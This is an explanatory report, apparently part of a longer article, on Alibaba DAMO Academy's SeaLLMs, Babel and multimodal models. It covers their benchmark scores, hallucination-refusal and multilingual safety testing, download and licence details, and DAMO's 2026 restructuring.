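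The best evidence on that question is a comparison of the two models before instruction tuning. SeaLLMs 3 averaged 56.8 per cent on M3Exam in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and Qwen2-7B averaged 54.6. Most of the gain was in Thai, which rose from 47.9 to 53.0, while Vietnamese did not change. English fell by 0.6 points and Chinese by 1.1, so the method largely protected them. Zhang and colleagues did not try ordinary continued pre-training on the same text, so we don't know whether it would have done better or worse.

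### How much SeaLLMs 3 added to Qwen2

After instruction tuning, the lead on M3Exam was smaller. SeaLLMs 3 averaged 59.2 per cent in the three Southeast Asian languages, compared with 57.9 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the Qwen team's own tuned version. The two tied in Indonesian. SeaLLMs 3 had a larger lead on SeaBench, a set of open-ended requests with follow-up questions, where it scored 6.31 out of 10 and Qwen2 scored 5.70, with GPT-4o as the grader. It also led by 73.1 to 68.4 per cent on a multilingual maths test.

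Translation results were more uneven. Zhang and colleagues used chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference version. SeaLLMs 3 averaged 36.5 across 12 languages, compared with 34.4 for version 2.5 and 31.3 for Qwen2. Khmer improved from 18.1 in version 2.5 to 27.3, and Lao from 15.5 to 26.3. But Malay fell from 51.3 to 45.0 and Tagalog from 45.6 to 38.5. English, Indonesian and Vietnamese also fell by about a point or less.

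The change of base model is the likely reason. Qwen2 scored only 42.4 in Malay and 37.9 in Tagalog. The group's training raised both scores, though Tagalog only barely, and the gains did not make up for the switch from Gemma.

### Invented entities and harmful questions

Starting with the first version, the group prepared safety data for individual countries on topics that are legally or culturally sensitive there. English safety data often omit these topics or conflict with local norms. For SeaLLMs 3, native speakers wrote seed questions and topic lists, and checked and edited the synthetic examples.

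The group also trained SeaLLMs 3 to admit ignorance. Its test for this, SeaRefuse, mixes ordinary factual questions with questions about people or things that do not exist. The score is

F1 = 2*R* / (2*R* + *W* + *M*)

where *R* is the number of correct refusals, *W* the number of answerable questions that the model wrongly refused, and *M* the number of invented entities that it failed to notice. A model therefore cannot do well by refusing everything. On the questions that linguists had refined by hand, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 81.7 for SeaLLMs 3 and 57.6 for Qwen2. (The scores they print for the five languages actually average 84.1 and 59.3, so there is a mistake somewhere, but the gap is about the same.)

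A program detected refusals by searching for keywords in the language of the question. This method may have favoured SeaLLMs 3, which had been trained to refuse this kind of question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.4 in English and zero in Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai. It may never have refused questions in those languages, or it may have refused them in English, which the keywords would have missed.

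To test responses to harmful requests, the group used MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful questions that some of its members had helped compile. SeaLLMs 3 had an average safe rate, the share of questions that received a harmless response, of 79.7 per cent across five languages, compared with 71.3 for Qwen2. Its rate in Javanese was only 60.0 per cent, but this was the highest of the six models, compared with 43.8 for Qwen2.

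GPT-4o made these judgements from English translations of the responses. A muddled or irrelevant answer could also be judged harmless, so a high safe rate does not prove that a model understood the question and declined to help. Other developers have had similar trouble with the region's languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that safeguard models, which screen requests and responses for harm, consistently performed worse in these languages than on English safety tests.

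### A group that wrote its own tests

The group that built the models also created the M3Exam, SeaBench and SeaRefuse benchmarks. This overlap matters least for M3Exam, since its questions come from real exams and have fixed answers. SeaBench is easier to doubt because another language model grades the answers.

*SeaExam and SeaBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly answered the doubt. SeaBench, which is separate from the "Sea-bench" in the first SeaLLMs paper, consists of 100 requests each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, all written by native speakers. For each language, a linguist compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. GPT-4o agreed with the linguists in 64.9 per cent of cases when ties were allowed and 91.3 per cent when they were not, against 33.3 and 50 per cent by chance. Because there was only one linguist per language, the results do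 not show how often two people would have agreed.

SeaExam, the other new test, has 5,451 questions from local exams. Liu and colleagues wanted an alternative to translated tests, whose questions tend to be about American subjects such as Hawaii. They compared nine models of similar size. Gemma-2-9B came first, with 62.4 per cent on SeaExam and 7.82 points on SeaBench, and their own SeaLLMs 3 came second, with 59.1 per cent and 6.57 points. That result makes it hard to argue that the group rigged the tests in favour of its own model. SeaLLMs 3 still beat Qwen2, which scored 6.09 on SeaBench, but by a slightly smaller margin than in the SeaLLMs 3 paper.

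### SEA-LION and Sailor

SeaLLMs' two main competitors were SEA-LION, from the national research programme AI Singapore, and Sailor, from Sea AI Lab, the research arm of the Singaporean internet company Sea. SeaLLMs 3 beat SEA-LION v2 and the first Sailor on both of the group's tests, but newer versions of both competitors soon came out.

Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-HELM*, tested models on language tasks, following instructions, conversation, culture and detecting toxic text. Zero on their scale corresponds to guessing:

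| Model | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Thai | Tamil | Filipino | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 3 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 47.6 | 9.5 | 41.4 | 39.6 |
| Sailor2-8B | 47.9 | 44.4 | 39.4 | 27.0 | 52.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 | 14.7 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| SEA-LION v3 (on Llama 3.1) | 60.6 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 60.3 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 60.0 |
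| SEA-LION v3 (on Gemma 2) | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 63.2 |

AI Singapore both runs this test and makes SEA-LION, so it has the same conflict of interest as DAMO's group. SeaLLMs 3 has a low average largely because of its score in Tamil, which it is supposed to support. Without Tamil, its average would be slightly higher than Sailor2's.

Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with no special regional training, beat both models, and Gemma-2-9B did better still. A regional model could fall behind within months because a company elsewhere released a stronger general one.

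Training on regional text could still achieve a lot. SEA-LION v3 improved on Llama 3.1 by 16 points and on Gemma 2 by about 3. According to *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), AI Singapore used 200 billion tokens for continued pre-training, 55 per cent of them in the region's languages, and then 16.8 million instruction examples. In the same paper, SeaLLMs 3 averaged 22.5 on a set of English tests, ahead of Sailor2 at 16.4.

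Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), of the National University of Singapore, compared the three families in *OPENSEAL*. They measured translation with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version. From English into ten other languages, SeaLLMs 3 scored 17.9, SEA-LION v3.5 scored 25.4 and Sailor2 scored 31.1. From Lao into English, SeaLLMs 3 scored 8.8 and Sailor2 scored 37.2. The three scored much closer together on reasoning tests. Nguyen, Qorib and Ng were presenting their own model and had some funding from AI Singapore, but they ranked Sailor2 above SEA-LION in translation.

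They also point out that DAMO has not disclosed how much data it used to train SeaLLMs 3. Sailor2 used 500 billion tokens. The neuron method may well have been far cheaper, as Zhang and colleagues say, but outsiders cannot tell how much quality the group lost by using it.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) introduces versions of the competing SEA-LION models built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, with 30 and 120 billion parameters. Researchers were still testing a SeaLLMs model in September 2026, in *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), but it was an audio model.

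### Babel

In March 2025 the group went beyond Southeast Asia with Babel, which covers the 25 most widely spoken languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Hausa. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Babel* that more than 90 per cent of the world's population speaks at least one of them.

The group made the network larger instead of training selected neurons. It copied some layers from the second half of Qwen2.5, added a little random noise to the copies and inserted them among the originals. The 7-billion-parameter model grew to 9 billion parameters and the 72-billion-parameter model to 83 billion.

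The position of the new layers affected performance. The larger Qwen2.5 model originally scored 79.5 per cent on a multilingual version of MMLU. Its score fell to 73.1 per cent with exact copies of layers placed among the existing ones, and to 9.4 per cent with the copies at the end. The group then trained the enlarged models on text in all the languages to recover the lost performance, and afterwards increased the share of training text in the languages that had the least.

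Babel-9B averaged 63.4 on six multilingual tests before instruction tuning, compared with 58.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-2-9B averaged 59.5 but scored slightly higher than Babel-9B on M3Exam and the multilingual MMLU. Babel-83B averaged 73.2, compared with 69.8 for Qwen2.5-72B, but scored lower in mathematics. The Babel models had both more parameters and more multilingual training than the Qwen models, so it is unclear from these scores how much each contributed.

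## Use by other developers and DAMO's narrower role, 2024 to 2026

There seems to be no public count of the people who used mPLUG-Owl, Video-LLaMA or SeaLLMs. Most of the evidence of their use comes from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a site where developers share code.

### Stars and downloads

Video-LLaMA had 3,140 GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark) on 21 October 2026, according to *Video-LLaMA*, a page on the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms. Ye and colleagues' mPLUG-Owl had 2,539 three days earlier, but its page also covers later versions of the model, whereas Video-LLaMA's covers only the first version.

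Both projects had almost stopped attracting new stars. mPLUG-Owl had 2,315 in November 2024 and gained 224 in nearly two years, but only about 8 of those came in the last twelve months. Video-LLaMA gained about 20 in its last twelve months. Video-LLaMA's last code update was on 4 June 2024, and mPLUG-Owl's was on 2 April 2025. VideoLLaMA 3 was also inactive, so research teams' habit of abandoning old code for a new version may not fully explain the lack of updates. It had 1,077 stars in December 2025, and its last code update was on 14 August that year, according to Good First Issue's *DAMO-NLP-SG/VideoLLaMA3*.

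People rarely take a star back, so the totals mostly show how much attention a project has ever had. They say little about whether anyone still runs the model. Downloads are closer to actual use, and Hugging Face shows the number for the past month:

| Model | Downloads in a month | When |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 104,000 | July 2025 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | about 2,000 | June 2026 |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 2,969 | undated |
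| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 19,025 | undated |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat | 29,700 | probably early 2025 |
| SeaLLM-7B-v2.5 | 12,700 | probably early 2025 |
| mPLUG-Owl3, most popular version | 174 | about June 2026 |

The two download figures for VideoLLaMA3-7B come from DAMO-NLP-SG's own page, *Frontier Multimodal Foundation Models for Video Understanding*, and a software vendor's listing, Mixpeek's *VideoLLaMA3-7B*. The earlier figure is about 50 times the later one. People may have switched to newer models, but a few heavy users could also account for much of the earlier figure, because a server that fetches the model every time it starts can generate thousands of downloads. The model's "likes" rose only from 63 to 77 over the same period.

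The SeaLLMs page also lists download figures for the versions without instruction tuning, which the group published so that others could train them on their own data. The 7-billion-parameter version had 131 downloads in the month when the chat version had 29,700. Most people apparently wanted a finished chatbot, though some may have trained the chat version further themselves.

### Reuse by researchers and software companies

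The best-documented use of these models is as baselines, the existing systems against which researchers compare new ones. POPE and MVBench used the image and video models this way, and SEA-HELM and OPENSEAL used SeaLLMs 3. This shows that other researchers knew the models and could run them, but not that they thought the models were good.

A few companies made the models easier to run. The chip company Nvidia put version 2.5 of SeaLLMs in its model catalogue, but NVIDIA's *seallms / seallm-7b-v2.5* describes it as a demonstration that is not for production use. Xinference, a program for running AI models on one's own computers, has SeaLLMs 3 as a built-in option, according to its *seallms-v3*. For mPLUG-Owl, Ye and colleagues linked to Replicate, a service that runs models for its customers.

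Outsiders contributed little to the development of Video-LLaMA. The paper's three authors made 131 of the 138 recorded changes to its code. Other people were at least trying it, since 89 users had reported problems or asked questions.

Alibaba had also hoped for commercial use. When SeaLLMs launched, Computer Weekly's *Alibaba debuts LLMs for Southeast Asia* reported that businesses would be able to use the models to build local chatbots and translation tools. Named businesses that did so are hard to find, although companies would have no obligation to announce it.

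### Licences

Commercial users also had to check the licences of the models that DAMO had built on. DAMO's code for mPLUG-Owl has an MIT licence and its code for Video-LLaMA has a BSD licence, both of which permit commercial use. But the language model inside each came from the first LLaMA, which Meta had released for non-commercial research only, and DAMO's licences could not remove that restriction.

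VideoLLaMA 3 avoided the problem with LLaMA by switching to Qwen, but its terms are still confusing. The project has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, yet according to the instructions in its GitHub repository, "the service" is a research preview for non-commercial use only. The instructions also refer users to Qwen's licences and to OpenAI's and Google's terms for data that their models generated. The wording is ambiguous, but "the service" probably means the online demonstration, in which case a company could still use the downloaded weights.

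Anyone using the weights, code or demonstration of the first version of SeaLLMs had to accept separate SeaLLMs Terms of Use. The group also told developers to do their own safety testing and follow local regulations. Version 1 was also subject to Meta's conditions for its base model, Llama 2, and version 2.5 to Google's conditions for Gemma. Version 3's base model, Qwen2-7B, had an Apache 2.0 licence, but the group released its chat model under a special SeaLLMs licence, so any extra restrictions on that version came from DAMO.

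### The size of Qwen's audience

Reuters, as cited by Digital Commerce 360, reported that by March 2026 Alibaba had released more than 400 open Qwen models, with over a billion downloads in total. The SeaLLMs models together had about 51,000 downloads in the one month for which figures exist.

The comparison is crude because Qwen's total covers about three years and many more models, and automated downloads inflate both figures. But the difference is far too large for these problems to explain. Qwen's consumer app also reached people who never download models. It had about 203 million monthly users in February 2026, up from 31 million in January.

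### What happened to the teams

The mPLUG team moved on to software that operates computers. GUI-Owl-1.5, released on Hugging Face in February 2026, is a family of models for working with the windows and buttons of a graphical interface. ToolCUA, released there in May, can also call other software tools directly. One GUI-Owl model had 3,680 downloads in a month, about 20 times as many as the most popular version of mPLUG-Owl3.

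Lidong Bing, who led the Singapore group, left Alibaba and is now chief AI scientist at the research institute of Shanda, a Chinese investment company. He reports to Shanda's chairman, Tianqiao Chen. Shanda's undated profile, *Lidong Bing*, does not show when he moved. The institute is to study how to make large models more usable and how AI relates to brain science. It is not clear where the other lead researchers on Video-LLaMA and SeaLLMs went.

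It is also unclear whether the Singapore group still works under DAMO. Its GitHub account was still called "Language Technology Lab at Alibaba DAMO Academy" in October 2026, but an account can keep its name after a team breaks up. The DAMO-NLP-SG page includes code for papers at two 2025 conferences, ACL and EMNLP, so some of the group's work still appeared that year.

The last general text model under the SeaLLMs name was version 3, released in July 2024. In 2025, the SeaLLMs project announced Babel and SeaLLMs-Audio, which extends the family to speech and other sounds. SeaLLMs-Audio seems to be the last release in the family. Both models were already on a copy of the SeaLLMs page from April 2025, at least a year and a half before December 2026.

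### From "4+X" to two research areas

DAMO as a whole had meanwhile narrowed its work from a broad programme called "4+X" to two areas, intelligence and computing, according to *Jack Ma's heavily invested institution has succeeded* (Huang, 2026), an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Intelligence covers medical AI, decision-making, video technology, genetics and embodied AI (AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world). Computing covers computing technology and processors that use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor can carry out.

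DAMO does not seem to have published this division itself. The *DAMO Academy* page on Alizila, Alibaba's news site, instead lists the academy's focus as AI, data analytics, robotics and financial technology. The most recent news on that page is from November 2024, so the description may be out of date. Huang's article also needs some care, because its English version attributes a promise of 100 billion yuan for DAMO to Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, but Alibaba itself had announced the spending in 2017.

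The academy's recruitment in 2026 supports Huang's account. On 6 August DAMO announced 15 research topics for graduates finishing in 2027, under Ali Star, a programme for top technical recruits. According to ifeng's *阿里达摩院开放15项芯片与AI研究课题，启动“阿里星”顶尖人才招募* (2026), the topics fall into chips and AI, which is close to the division between computing and intelligence. The AI topics include large foundation models for medicine, medical agents that combine several kinds of data, industrial decision-making and future standards for AI video. The chip topics include compilers, RISC-V processors and faster ways to run large models. DAMO therefore still works on large language models, but mostly to use them in medicine and industry or to run them on its chips.

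Huang thinks DAMO kept work already proven in practice and dropped what was vague, slow or hard to apply. That fits the self-driving laboratory, where about 100 people moved to Cainiao and nearly 200 lost their jobs, according to TechNode's *Alibaba DAMO Academy's senior researcher Shen Jiaxiang resigns* (2023). It fits the surviving programme less well, because that includes robots and a new type of server processor, which are also slow, expensive projects.

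### Cancer scans, weather and processors

Medical AI is the strongest example for Huang's argument. DAMO's best-known medical system, PANDA, looks for pancreatic cancer in plain CT scans, which are taken without injected contrast dye. These scans are cheap and common, but they show soft tissue poorly, and doctors have mostly used them for other problems, such as lung nodules and fractures. PANDA picks up slight differences in density that people tend to miss, so it can check scans taken for other reasons.

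DAMO's researchers tested PANDA on the records of 20,530 patients and found 31 lesions that doctors had missed. According to Huang, surgeons then cured two patients with early-stage cancer, though this does not show how many lives routine screening would save. DAMO estimates that checking one plain scan for several cancers would cost less than 200 yuan (about $28), compared with at least 3,000 yuan for the usual separate tests.

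DAMO's medical work has also extended to Singapore, where it is working with NHG Health to test early-detection tools for five conditions, including pancreatic cancer and osteoporosis, at Tan Tock Seng Hospital, according to Harme (2025) in *Alibaba DAMO Academy partners to drive AI in health, climate*. DAMO has also built Baguan, a weather model that produces regional forecasts for uses such as electricity generation and farming. Harme also reported that DAMO and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, planned to explore working together on robots.

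DAMO launched the Xuantie C950 processor design on 24 March 2026. It runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz and was the first RISC-V design to score above 70 with a single core on SPECint2006, an old but widely used test of general computing speed, according to 李 (2026), in *玄铁RISC-V生态大会在沪举行,玄铁CPU已落地200多款量产芯片*. Nick Brown, a University of Edinburgh researcher who tried it early, called it the first RISC-V processor comparable with mainstream server products. He was speaking at DAMO's own event, so more independent tests would be useful. DAMO also introduced two add-on engines that let its processors run large language models, including a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Other companies can build chips from the Xuantie designs, and by the launch more than 200 types of chip using them had reached mass production.

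DAMO designs only some of Alibaba's chips. The company's specialised AI processors come from T-Head, its chip unit. T-Head announced the newest, the Zhenwu V900, in September 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*.

In June 2026 DAMO offered free licences for 100 of its AI patents, covering image, video and 3D vision technology, as Sina's *达摩院宣布免费开放100件AI专利许可* (2026) reported. A patent licence lets other companies use an invention but, unlike publishing weights, does not give them a trained model.

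### Who builds Alibaba's general models

Alibaba reorganised its work on general models several times in 2026. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical leader, and Yu Bowen, who had led the later stages of training, both resigned in early March. Alibaba set up a task force under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, and in mid-March brought nearly all its AI businesses together in a group called Alibaba Token Hub.

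On 8 June Alibaba merged Tongyi Lab with Future Life Lab, a video-model team from its shopping business, to form Token Foundry. Wu leads the new unit directly, according to Chen's *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (2026). Token Foundry belongs to Token Hub and develops Qwen, according to DoNews' *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026). Token Hub also has a separate Qwen business unit. Alibaba later made Dayiheng Liu head of the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in Osawa's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

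Token Foundry develops scientific models as well as general ones. In June it released LOGOS, an open model that treats proteins, small molecules and materials as sequences of text. Its partner was Renmin University of China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Open-Sources Unified Scientific AI Model* (2026). Protein research is close to DAMO's work on genetics, so the two organisations are not simply divided between applied science and general AI.

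The June reorganisation also made Zhou Jingren Alibaba's chief scientist and head of the new Alibaba AI Future Research Institute, which is to work on frontier AI and next-generation technology. Alibaba does not appear to have explained how the institute and DAMO will divide this research.
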